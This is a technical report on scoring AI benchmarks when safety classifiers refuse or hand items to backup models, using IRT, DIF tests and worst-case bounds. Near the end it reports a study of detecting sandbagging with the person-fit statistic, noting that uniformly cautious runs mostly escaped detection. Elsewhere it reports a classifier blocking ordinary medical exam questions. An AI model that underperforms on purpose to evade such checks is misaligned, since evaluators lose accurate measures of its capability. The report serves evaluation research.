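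Keyword matching flags responses that contain phrases such as "I can't help with". It takes little compute and works on text from any model, but it misses refusals that have no text. Used alone, it would have missed all of Fable 5's original RareBench refusals and most of its refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, because those responses were empty. It can also flag answers that aren't refusals, especially in medicine, where a good answer may mention that a patient refused treatment or that the model cannot rule out a fracture.

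Okonkwo and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if either the stop reason or a keyword pattern indicated one. This finds more refusals than either method alone, but it keeps the keyword search's false positives. They interpret the 39 MedXpertQA refusals that contained clinical reasoning as answers that a safeguard blocked. This is plausible, but accidental keyword matches would look the same in the totals, so telling the two apart would require checking the stop reason for each response.

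A third method is to have another language model, called a judge, read each response and assign a code. A judge can recognise an unusually worded refusal and may be able to distinguish a refusal from an abstention. Its verdict can also depend on how the evaluator words the instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items. Each judge was given an item under two equivalent instructions, twice per instruction. The repeats showed how often a judge gave different verdicts under the same wording, so the researchers could subtract this noise from the effect of rewording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most on the one that asked for a rating from one to five.

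None of those tasks involved spotting refusals, so the size of the effect may differ for refusals. Still, the results favour having a judge choose among fixed codes rather than rate how evasive a response is. Judges can also refuse, and this could be common when they have to read answers about pathogens. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded their judges' refusals separately from unreadable verdicts.

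The methods work best in sequence. When a provider reports the model name and stop reason, these are enough to code most responses, and a judge can then code the rest from their text. People should check a sample of the results, especially responses that could be coded as either refusal or abstention, because the two codes lead to different scores.

### One set of results under four rules

The choice of scoring rule can more than halve a benchmark score. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as backups (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). On SRE Bench, a backup contributed to 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with the backups' help and 10.69% when every task a backup contributed to counted as a failure.

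These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passes. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks ended in a pass. These counts are enough to apply all four of the usual scoring rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts as wrong | 28 / 262 | 10.7% |
| Refusal left out | 28 / 67 | 41.8% |
| Fallback answer accepted | 60 / 262 | 22.9% |
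| Refusal as its own category | 28 passed, 39 failed, 195 refused | 10.7%, 14.9% and 74.4% |

### Counting refusals as wrong

Under this rule, the score measures the service a customer gets with no backup for when the model refuses. A developer can't raise the score by making a model refuse more, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model would have answered. Refusals and abstentions are scored the same way, so confusing them doesn't change the score.

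The main objection is that a stricter classifier can lower the score even if the model behind it has not changed. In a response matrix, the resulting zeros look like evidence of low ability and produce the DIF described earlier.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark's subject matter. The table gives Vals AI's scores for Fable 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported them, and for Fable 5.1.

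| Model and benchmark | Fallback accepted | Refusal counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |

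Refusals lowered Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions by more than 37 points but barely changed its score on the Vals Index, which is a composite. A reader who saw only the composite score could easily conclude that refusals were unimportant.

The difference between the two columns is the share of items on which the tested model refused and the backup then succeeded. On GPQA Diamond this share was 37.6%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%, which makes the 55.56% a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

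### Leaving refusals out

An evaluator who wants to measure capability can divide the number of correct answers by the number of items the model answered. Okonkwo and colleagues report this figure next to the raw score wherever Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the items.

The usual objection to excluding refusals from the score is that it rewards a model for avoiding hard items. If a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and declines the other 40, excluding the refusals raises its score from 60% to 100%, though its ability hasn't changed. A developer could exploit this to inflate a model's score.

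A model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer has shown a limit of its capability, so abstentions should stay in the denominator of a capability score. Refusals, however, don't necessarily fall on hard items, because a classifier reacts to the topic of a question, and easy questions can have alarming topics. An evaluator can check whether refusals fall on hard items.

Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. The other three models got 215 of those 258 questions right. Since Fable 5 gave only 36 wrong answers, it must have refused at least 179 of the 215. That is 81% of its refusals, so Fable 5 was not mainly refusing hard questions.

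The case is weaker for PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts. Fable 5 missed 350 questions, including 200 it refused. Only 34.6% of the 350 were questions that every other model got right, so at most 121 of the refusals can have been on questions that were easy in this sense.

Scoring every model on the same items makes a comparison fairer. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, does this with the tasks that Fable 5 completed without a backup. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This removes differences in item difficulty, but the result applies only to the kinds of task that Fable 5 accepts.

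Sometimes too few items remain for any comparison. Fable 5.1 answered 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, one of the benchmarks LatchBio used. LatchBio found it difficult to measure how Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differed in capability because the samples had shrunk and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

IRT handles blanks better than a percentage does. The equation for θ includes only the items a model answered, and each item's curve accounts for its difficulty, so skipping hard items does not automatically raise the estimate. The estimate still rises if a model skips the particular items it would have gotten wrong. Model B in the six-item example passed all four items it answered, and the equation has no finite solution for a perfect row because a higher θ always fits better. The analyst has to assume a distribution for θ to get an estimate for B.

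### Why refusals are not missing at random

Leaving refusals out treats them as missing data. Statisticians call data *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given everything the analyst has recorded. A plain average over the answered items needs the stronger condition that the missing items are no different from the others.

Refusals fail the stronger condition. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused nearly every task on pathogen biology but never refused tasks involving model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. If refusals depended only on topic, an analyst could record each task's topic and adjust for it.

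But some safeguards also react to what the model writes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect when someone asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. A detailed, correct answer to a dangerous question seems more likely to set off such a classifier than a vague or mistaken one. Correct answers would then go missing more often than wrong ones, and the score on the remaining items would understate the model's capability. No adjustment for topic would fix this. This pattern of missing answers would also violate the gate model's assumption that a refusal carries no information about whether the answer would have been right.

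The bias runs the other way if the evaluator mistakes abstentions for refusals, because the missing answers would then mostly have been wrong.

### Accepting the fallback answer

If a backup model answers whatever the first model refuses, the combined score applies to an app that has the same backup. Vals AI did this because it saw many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 handled any task that Fable 5 refused, which mainly affected GPQA, MMLU Pro, MMMU and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

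Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, also used Opus 4.8 as the backup for Fable 5. Its Intelligence Index combined ten benchmarks, and Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9. The backup took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It took over on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work.

Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but 9% of the questions went to its backup, Opus 4.8. Fable 5's own correct answers made up between 44% of the test, if Opus 4.8 got all of those questions right, and 53%, if it got none right. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole test, and at that rate it would have contributed about four of the 53 points.

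In general, if a share r of the items goes to the backup,

score = (1 − r) × (tested model's pass rate on the items it answers) + r × (backup's pass rate on the items it receives).

A better backup therefore raises the score of a model that has not changed. We can also use the formula to check published figures. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took part, and 22.0% overall. If all tasks count equally, r, the share of tasks where Opus 4.8 took part, must be about 15%. But the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, so the figures probably come from different sets of tasks or use different weights.

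Accepting fallback answers puts two test-takers in one row of the response matrix. Suppose Fable 5 has θ = 2 and its backup has θ = 1. On an item with a = 1 and b = 1, Fable 5 would pass with probability 0.73 and the backup with probability 0.50. The item response model fits one θ to the whole row, so the estimate falls between the two values and depends on how many items set off the classifier. A benchmark with more biology questions would give a lower θ for the same pair of models.

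If the backup also has its own row, its answers appear in both rows, and the two are no longer independent. In long tasks, a single item can combine both models' output, since Fable 5 may do half the work before the backup takes over. When fitting a capability model, the evaluator should enter "refused" in Fable 5's row and use the backup's answers, if at all, only in the backup's row.

### Keeping refusal as its own category

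On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, answered 2.8% wrongly and refused 17.4%. An evaluator can use these figures to compute the score with refusals either counted as wrong or left out. The three figures can't be recovered from a single score, because a model that refused nothing could also score 79.7%. Recording refusals separately also lets the evaluator model willingness to answer as a second latent trait.

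The disadvantage is that three figures don't produce a ranking. To get one, a buyer has to decide how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer, and buyers will disagree. The categories are also only as accurate as the method for detecting refusals.

Some scoring systems give all non-answers the same weight, whatever their cause. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this measure treats refusing and admitting ignorance alike. Crediting admitted ignorance makes sense in a test of whether a model invents facts. But a model that refuses because the question mentions a virus gets the same credit, although its refusal does not show whether it knows the limits of its knowledge.

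AA-Omniscience also shows why an evaluator should report attempts separately from accuracy. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also attempted a larger share of the questions it did not get right (72.6% against 63.6%). These differences cancelled out, so both models received the same overall score.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who records refusals separately from wrong answers can bound their effect on the score. Suppose a model answers R of N items correctly and refuses F. If it had attempted every item, its score would have been between R/N, if it got all the refused items wrong, and (R + F)/N, if it got them all right. The width of this range is F/N, the refusal rate.

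MedQA has 1,273 questions, of which Fable 5 answered 1,015 correctly and 36 wrongly and refused 222:

- Lower bound: 1,015 / 1,273 = 79.7%
- Answered questions only: 1,015 / 1,051 = 96.6%
- Upper bound: 1,237 / 1,273 = 97.2%

The score on answered questions always falls within the bounds, and is the score the model would get if it passed the refused questions at the same rate as the others. Okonkwo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 95.3% to 97.5% for this score, which covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. The uncertainty from refusals is much larger, at 17.4 percentage points.

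The same calculation for five of their benchmarks shows where the ranking could change depending on how refusals are treated. A RareBench answer is correct if it puts the right disease first.

| Benchmark | Fable 5, lower bound | Fable 5, answered items | Fable 5, upper bound | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 65.0% | 81.3% | 85.0% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
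| MedXpertQA, text | 57.7% | 66.1% | about 70% | 50.5% to 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 73.8% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 55.0% to 67.2% |
| RareBench | 0.4% | 66.7% | 99.7% | 20.9% to 27.7% |

Fable 5 scored higher than the other models on both versions of MedXpertQA even when every refusal counted as wrong, so its lead there does not depend on any assumption about refusals. On MedQA and PubMedQA, the other models' scores lie inside Fable 5's bounds, so the data alone are not enough to determine which model is most capable.

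The RareBench bounds are almost as wide as possible. The 66.7% comes from four correct answers out of six, far too few to support a comparison. Okonkwo and colleagues say the published score of 0.36% was computed on those six responses, but it is four out of 1,122. Reports should give the denominator next to any score of this kind.

Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds. One is that Fable 5 would have correctly answered every MedQA question that it refused and the other three models all got right. There were at least 179 of these, which raises the lower bound to 1,194 out of 1,273, or 93.8%. The assumption is plausible for a strong model but not certain, since even strong models miss some questions that others find easy. If it holds, Fable 5's score would lie between 93.8% and 97.2%, which rules out the large decline in medical knowledge that the raw score seems to show. GPT-5's score of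 96.0% falls within that range, so the bounds do not establish that Fable 5 has more medical knowledge than GPT-5.

### Scores that change with the safeguards

A refusal rate describes a model and its safeguards on a particular date. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 before Anthropic changed its biology classifier on August 7, 2026. They could not determine why the model refused ordinary exam questions, which seemed far outside the documented purpose of the safeguards. The likely explanation, based on Anthropic's account of the update, is that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company worked on a more precise classifier.

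In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic especially wanted to reduce them for everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a backup. Finding the new refusal rate on MedQA would require rerunning the benchmark, because the questions people ask in an app differ from those in a medical exam. The backup had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by then, so even a score that accepted fallback answers could differ from the one in June. Two rows labelled "Claude Fable 5" may therefore describe different test-takers, so the log needs to include the date and the name of the backup.

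Changes to the benchmarks also make versions harder to compare. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 in September, with the backups producing about 4% of the output tokens. The June figure of 8% counted tasks, which vary in how many tokens they use, so the two figures don't show that fallback had halved. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for the version released in November, again with fallback on. Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the benchmarks in its index on October 27, and the highest score on the new version of the index at its launch was 58, so the lower score isn't evidence of a decline either.

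The score of 65 does not show how much of it came from Fable 5.2 itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An evaluator with access to both could therefore give Mythos the items that Fable refuses and replace some assumptions about the missing answers with data.

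## Testing items and single models for the effect of refusal

Once the log separates refusals from wrong answers, an evaluator can check whether refusals make an item harder to pass for one group of models than for another group of equal capability. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results.
2. Choose a matching score, which stands in for capability.
3. Remove suspect items from the matching score.
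4. Test each item for DIF.
5. Correct for the number of tests.
6. Read the flagged items together with their refusal codes.

### Choosing the groups

The groups should differ in willingness to answer for a reason the evaluator knows beforehand, such as only one group having a safety classifier. Sorting models by how often they refused the items under test would be circular, because the frequent refusers would fail those items more often by construction. Grouping by developer is easiest, but developers' models also differ in their training data, so a flag has more possible explanations.

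Near-copies of one model can also distort a group. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) sorted models into five families, such as Llama and Qwen, and kept at most five versions of a family from any one owner. Without this cap, one prolific owner's habits could look like a trait of the whole family.

### Choosing the matching score

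The usual matching score is the number of items a model passed, sometimes excluding the item under test. If one group refuses many of the scored items, the score underestimates that group's capability, and the test then compares its models with less capable models from the other group.

Suppose every item has a = 1 and b = 0. Models in group A always answer, while models in group B refuse some items 40% of the time and always answer the rest. A group B model with θ = 2 passes 53% of the items it sometimes refuses and 88% of the others. The table compares this model with the group A model that has the same expected matching score.

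| Share of matching items that group B sometimes refuses | Matched group A model passes | Group B's gap on refused items | Group B's gap on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | −35 points | 0 |
| 10% | 85% | −32 points | +4 points |
| 50% | 70% | −18 points | +18 points |
| 90% | 56% | −4 points | +32 points |
| All | 53% | 0 | No other items |

When refusals affect half the matching items, the test detects only half of the true gap on the refused items and shows an equal gap in group B's favour on items that no model refused. The gap appears larger on the unrefused items when measured in odds, because the odds of passing differ by a factor of 3.1 on those items and 2.1 on the refused ones.

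### Removing suspect items

Purification, which drops flagged items from the matching score and tests again, works when few items are affected. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related method that picks the 40 items with the least apparent DIF as anchors. The table shows how many of the chosen anchors actually had DIF.

| Items with DIF | DIF in both directions | DIF all in one direction | Anchors chosen at random |
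|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 25% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 40% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% | 50% |

Refusals scored as failures all bias the results in the same direction, so the third column applies. Once half the items are affected, we cannot tell from the responses alone whether group B does badly on one half or unusually well on the other. Anchor items without DIF can also be scarce for reasons other than refusal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that on average 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, show DIF relative to English.

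An evaluator can use the refusal log to build the matching score from items that no model refused, provided those items test the same capability as the refused ones. For pathogen biology, the tasks on zebrafish and mice that Fable 5.1 never refused would be a reasonable start, though a model could know more about mice than about viruses.

Evaluators can also match models too closely. Zheng and Yang match models on up to 128 statistical dimensions before looking for differences between families. If one of those dimensions tracks willingness, the matching removes the effect that an evaluator of refusals wants to find. Stewart and colleagues similarly warn about matching on a score from the same narrow set of items as the item being tested.

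### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups within bands of models with similar matching scores. In this invented example, each band contains 100 models from each group. The reference group always answers, and the other group refuses 40% of the time.

| Capability band | Reference group, passed and failed | Refusing group, passed and failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
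| Low | 12 and 88 | 7 and 93 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 | 2.3 |
| High | 88 and 12 | 53 and 47 | 6.5 |

In each band, let A and B be the reference group's passes and failures, C and D the refusing group's passes and failures, and N the total number of models. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N).

The top sum is 5.58 + 17.50 + 20.68 = 43.76 and the bottom sum is 3.08 + 7.50 + 3.18 = 13.76, so α is about 3.2. Among models of similar capability, the reference group's odds of passing are about 3.2 times the refusing group's.

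Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts this ratio, α, to a scale called delta. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives the formula, −2.35 ln(α), and the three size classes. DIF is negligible (class A) if the absolute value of delta is below 1 or delta does not differ significantly from zero. DIF is large (class C) if the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other cases are class B. Here delta is −2.35 × 1.157 = −2.7, and the minus sign means that the item favours the reference group.

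The chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The reference group passed 150 times. If group made no difference, the reference group would have about half of the passes in each band, or 120 in total. The statistic is calculated by subtracting a correction of 0.5 from the surplus of 30, squaring the result and dividing by the variance, which is 26.8 for these counts. That gives 32.4, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from 2.1 to 4.8, so the item belongs in class C.

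Few evaluators have 300 models in each group. With eight models per group in each band, similar pass rates would give roughly 1, 4 and 7 passes in the reference group and 1, 2 and 4 in the refusing group. The estimates hardly change, with α at 3.1 and delta again at −2.7. But the chi-square statistic falls to 1.7, and the confidence interval for α runs from 0.8 to 12. Under the ETS rules, the same effect now counts as negligible instead of large because it no longer differs significantly from zero.

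By a normal approximation, a study of this size would have about a 20% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would require about 26 models per group in each band, but Stewart and colleagues had 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models to divide among three bands.

The test needs only group labels, a matching score and enough models from both groups in each band. Zhang and colleagues could not compute it for about 32% of their combinations of item and language, because the bands were empty or too sparse. Stata's *DIF — Introduction to differential item functioning* describes it as formally a test of uniform DIF that can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF. It can detect refusal DIF because the refusing group does worse on the item in every band, so the differences add up. But a single α of 3.2 does not show the rise from 1.8 to 6.5 across the bands that the gate model predicts.

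### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can test for that pattern. With S for the matching score and G equal to 1 for the refusing group and 0 for the reference group, the analyst fits

log-odds of passing = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>S + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>(S × G).

A nonzero β<sub>2</sub> with β<sub>3</sub> at zero indicates uniform DIF. If the interaction term β<sub>3</sub> is nonzero, the gap changes with capability, which is non-uniform DIF. The analyst fits the model with and without each term and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would.

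If the three bands in the large example have scores of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.99 in the reference group and 1.25 in the refusing group. Adding the interaction improves the fit (chi-square ≈ 6.7, p ≈ 0.01). Refusals on a capability test should make both β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> negative. With eight models per group in each band and the same pass rates, the chi-square would be about 0.5, so a small study has almost no chance of detecting the interaction.

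The fitted lines in this example cross at a score of about −1.4, just below the lowest band, although the gate model's curves never cross. The crossing comes from fitting a straight line to a curve that levels off, so the evaluator should ignore it.

Logistic regression doesn't require bands or a fitted IRT model, but both groups must cover the same range of scores. Otherwise, the comparison depends on extending the lines beyond the data. Versions without the interaction term, including the one that Stewart and colleagues used as a secondary check, test only for uniform DIF.

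### Tests that compare fitted curves

Lord's chi-square compares the item's IRT parameters directly. The analyst estimates the 2PL curve separately in each group, uses anchor items to put both on one scale, and checks whether *a* and *b* differ by more than their sampling error. For difficulty alone, Halpin gives a simpler version,

z = (b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub>) / √(var(b<sub>1</sub>) + var(b<sub>0</sub>)).

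If an item's estimated difficulty is 0 in one group and 1.6 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.2, then z is 5.7. Without sound anchors to adjust for it, a half-unit difference in ability between the groups would shift every item's z by about 1.8.

The likelihood-ratio test fits the model twice to the data from both groups together. The first fit gives the item the same *a* and *b* in both groups, and the second lets them differ. If the item has no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

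Both tests detect non-uniform DIF if the analyst compares *a* as well as *b*. They need good anchors and enough models to estimate a curve in each group. The 4PL can represent the ceiling that refusals create, but it needs more data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted it to eight safety benchmarks with about 170 models and found that the extra parameters made the fitting procedure fail on several of the benchmarks.

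With a few dozen models, Mantel-Haenszel or logistic regression is more realistic. With hundreds of distinct models, the curve-based tests give more detail about how the item differs.

### A study of humans and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) ran two of these tests side by side on responses to a 22-item high-school chemistry exam and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each exam 20 times. For each item, the researchers matched chatbots and people on their scores on all the other items.

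Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 items. Logistic regression flagged 20, all of them among those 46 but each in the opposite direction. Swapped labels are a more likely explanation than disagreement between the methods, which is how the researchers interpret the result. On chemistry item 6, for instance, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel list shows a chatbot advantage. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by comparing each flag with the raw pass rates.

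The researchers also ran a placebo test, replacing the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times, so that any flag was a false one. The counts in their table for the entrance exam add up to 67 false flags in 2,000 Mantel-Haenszel tests, or about 3%. This is within the 5% that the significance level allows, but the researchers concluded that the method was too noisy to use alone. Logistic regression gave no false flags on that exam, partly because the researchers also required a minimum improvement in fit. On the chemistry test it wrongly flagged three items in more than 10% of the placebo runs, and all three correlated very weakly with the rest of the test.

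The placebo test misses a more serious problem. Its fake groups consist of separate students, but the 120 chatbot runs come from six systems. If one chatbot misreads a diagram, it may misread it in all 20 runs, and the tests will count this as 20 independent failures.

Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items and found that chatbots did relatively well on questions with formal rules and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. But the researchers counted skipped questions and invalid answers as wrong, so non-answers could account for some of the chatbots' apparent weaknesses. For example, a chatbot might refuse to answer a question about a hazardous reaction.

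### Correcting for many tests

Testing 400 items at the 5% level produces about 20 false flags even if no item has DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* concludes that when a test flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable proportion of the flags could be errors. Stricter thresholds reduce false flags but miss more items with real DIF.

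The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 400 items, each one has to reach p < 0.000125. The refused item in the example would still meet this threshold about 97% of the time with 100 models per group in each band, but less than 1% of the time with eight.

Stewart and colleagues instead simulate 5,000 response matrices from a fitted IRT model with no DIF, keep the group labels as they are, and record the largest DIF statistic in each matrix. They flag an item only if its statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of those maxima. This reduced their Mantel-Haenszel flags from 94 to 13. But the simulation treats the models as independent test-takers, so it can't correct for shared behaviour among one developer's models.

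The evaluator can use the refusal log to reduce the number of tests. If the log shows that a classifier blocks virology, the evaluator can use Shealy and Stout's procedure to test all the virology items as one bundle. The bundle, like the groups, should not depend on the responses under test, so the evaluator should define it by topic or from refusals in a separate run.

### Retesting the answered items

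The gate model provides a direct way to check whether refusals caused a flag. When a model answers, its probability of being correct is σ(a(θ − b)), which does not depend on w, the chance of answering. If refusals caused the DIF, it should therefore disappear when the evaluator excludes them from the item's results.

In the large example, the refusing group answered 60 times in each band. Its 7, 30 and 53 passes give rates of 12%, 50% and 88%, the same as the reference group's, so the common odds ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.0. The bands must stay as they were, based on items that nobody refused, or the matching score will reintroduce the problem the retest is meant to remove.

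The retest can mislead when refusals depend on what the answer would have been. Suppose 50 of the 100 models in the middle band of each group would answer correctly, and 40 models in one group refuse.

| Who refuses | Correct among the 60 that answer | Odds ratio after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that would be right and 20 that would be wrong | 30 (50%) | 1.0 |
| 30 that would be right and 10 that would be wrong | 20 (33%) | 2.0 |
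| 10 that would be right and 30 that would be wrong | 40 (67%) | 0.5 |

A classifier that reacts to detailed, correct answers about dangerous subjects could produce the second row. The group then still looks weaker after the retest, although its capability is the same. Abstentions would produce the third row if the evaluator coded them as refusals, which makes the group look stronger than it is.

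Selection can also hide a real weakness. If only 40 of the 100 models know the answer, and 20 of the others decline because they are unsure, then 40 of the 80 answers are correct. The retest shows 50% in both groups and no DIF.

Wide bands cause a subtler error when the strongest models in a band have the strictest safeguards. The models that answer are then weaker on average than the whole band, so the refusing group looks slightly worse than it should, even when refusals do not depend on the answer.

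To help interpret the result, the evaluator runs the same DIF test with refusal as the outcome. This shows whether matched models differ in how often they decline the item. In the example, the refusal rates are 0% and 40% in every band.

| Refusals count as failures | Answered items only | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| DIF | No DIF | Whether refusal rates differ between the groups, and whether any refusals are really abstentions |
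| DIF | Same direction | Training data, the answer key, and classifiers that block correct answers |
| DIF | Opposite direction | Abstentions coded as refusals |
| No DIF | DIF | Whether refusals cancel an advantage, such as having seen the item in training |

"No DIF" in a small sample often means only that the test lacked power. Leaving out refusals reduces the number of responses, and an item can lose its DIF flag for that reason alone. The evaluator should therefore compare the odds ratios from the original test and the retest, with their confidence intervals.

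Deleting the flagged items is usually a poor response. If a classifier blocks virology questions, deleting them removes virology from the benchmark for every model. Deleting items can also change close rankings. Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF between families, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this reversed the order of 47.1% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. The median for random halves of the same length and mix was 18.5%. They didn't record refusals, so the result shows only that close rankings depend on which items a benchmark contains.

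### Checking a single model with person-fit

DIF tests need groups, but an evaluator may have only one new model and a benchmark with known item parameters. *Person-fit* statistics check whether a single row of the response matrix is plausible for a model with the estimated θ. The best known is l<sub>z</sub>. For the 2PL it is

l<sub>z</sub> = Σ (u<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>) a<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>) / √( Σ P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>) [a<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>)]² ),

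where u<sub>j</sub> is the recorded 1 or 0 and P<sub>j</sub> is the expected chance of a pass. Failing an easy item makes the top sum more negative, and so does passing a hard one. The bottom line scales the result so that a typical row on a long test scores near zero and a very strange row scores far below it.

In the six-item benchmark from the start, model A passed the four easiest items, while model B refused items 2 and 3 and passed the rest. If every item has a = 1.5 and the difficulties are −2, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2, both models get the same θ, about 0.61, but model A's l<sub>z</sub> is 0.9 and model B's is −4.7. Most of model B's negative value comes from the two refusals, and the rest from passing the two hardest items. Six items are too few for a real test, but the example shows that l<sub>z</sub> can distinguish response patterns that give the same θ.

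Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l<sub>z</sub> could detect *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. They used 196 direct requests for harmful behaviour from HarmBench. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should act with maximum caution. Depending on the condition, the instruction applied to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to items containing a trigger phrase.

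HarmBench rewards refusal, so extra caution raised the score. The experiment therefore tested whether l<sub>z</sub> detects a model that refuses more than usual on some items, rather than one that hides its capability. Detecting extra refusals is closer to this report's subject.

The researchers set the cutoff at −0.87, which flags 10% of the 171 ordinary models in their comparison set. They tried three wordings of the prompt.

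| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Range across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category only | 28 of 31 (90%) | 80% to 100% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | 90% to 100% |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | 18% to 70% |

The statistic missed most of the runs where the model was cautious throughout, because the whole row looked like an ordinary model's with a higher θ. A second check caught 84% of these runs by comparing the new θ with the model's earlier one, but it requires an earlier result from the same model. The researchers tested prompted models, and they caution that a model trained to vary its responses might be harder to catch.

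The 10% false-positive rate matters if sandbagging is rare. If 5 models in 100 sandbag selectively and l<sub>z</sub> catches 90% of them, it will flag four or five sandbaggers and nine or ten ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

The statistic would often also flag a model that refuses heavily on a capability benchmark. A classifier that blocks one topic makes the model fail easy items on that topic, while the model still passes hard items on others. Fable 5's MedQA results would very probably show this pattern, since most of its refusals were on questions that the other three models all answered correctly. The statistic uses only passes and failures, so it cannot distinguish a refusal policy from an attempt to hide capability.

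Refusing every item at the same rate can still get a model flagged, unlike the uniform caution on HarmBench. On the earlier test of half easy and half hard items, a model with θ = 2 that answered 60% of the time got the same total as one with θ of about −0.5, but it passed fewer easy items and more hard ones. With 100 such items, the refusing model's l<sub>z</sub> would average about −7. If every item had the same difficulty, the refusals would not produce this pattern.

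Refusals can also distort the calibration. If most of the models used to estimate the item parameters refused the same questions, those questions will look hard, and another model that refuses them will seem normal. The evaluator should therefore estimate the parameters from answered items where possible. They can then recompute θ and l<sub>z</sub> for the suspect model with its refusals left blank to see whether the refusals explain the flag. If the remaining responses still fit badly, they can check the wrong answers on easy items, the answer key, and whether the model saw some of the hard items in training.

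## An audit of HarmBench from start to finish

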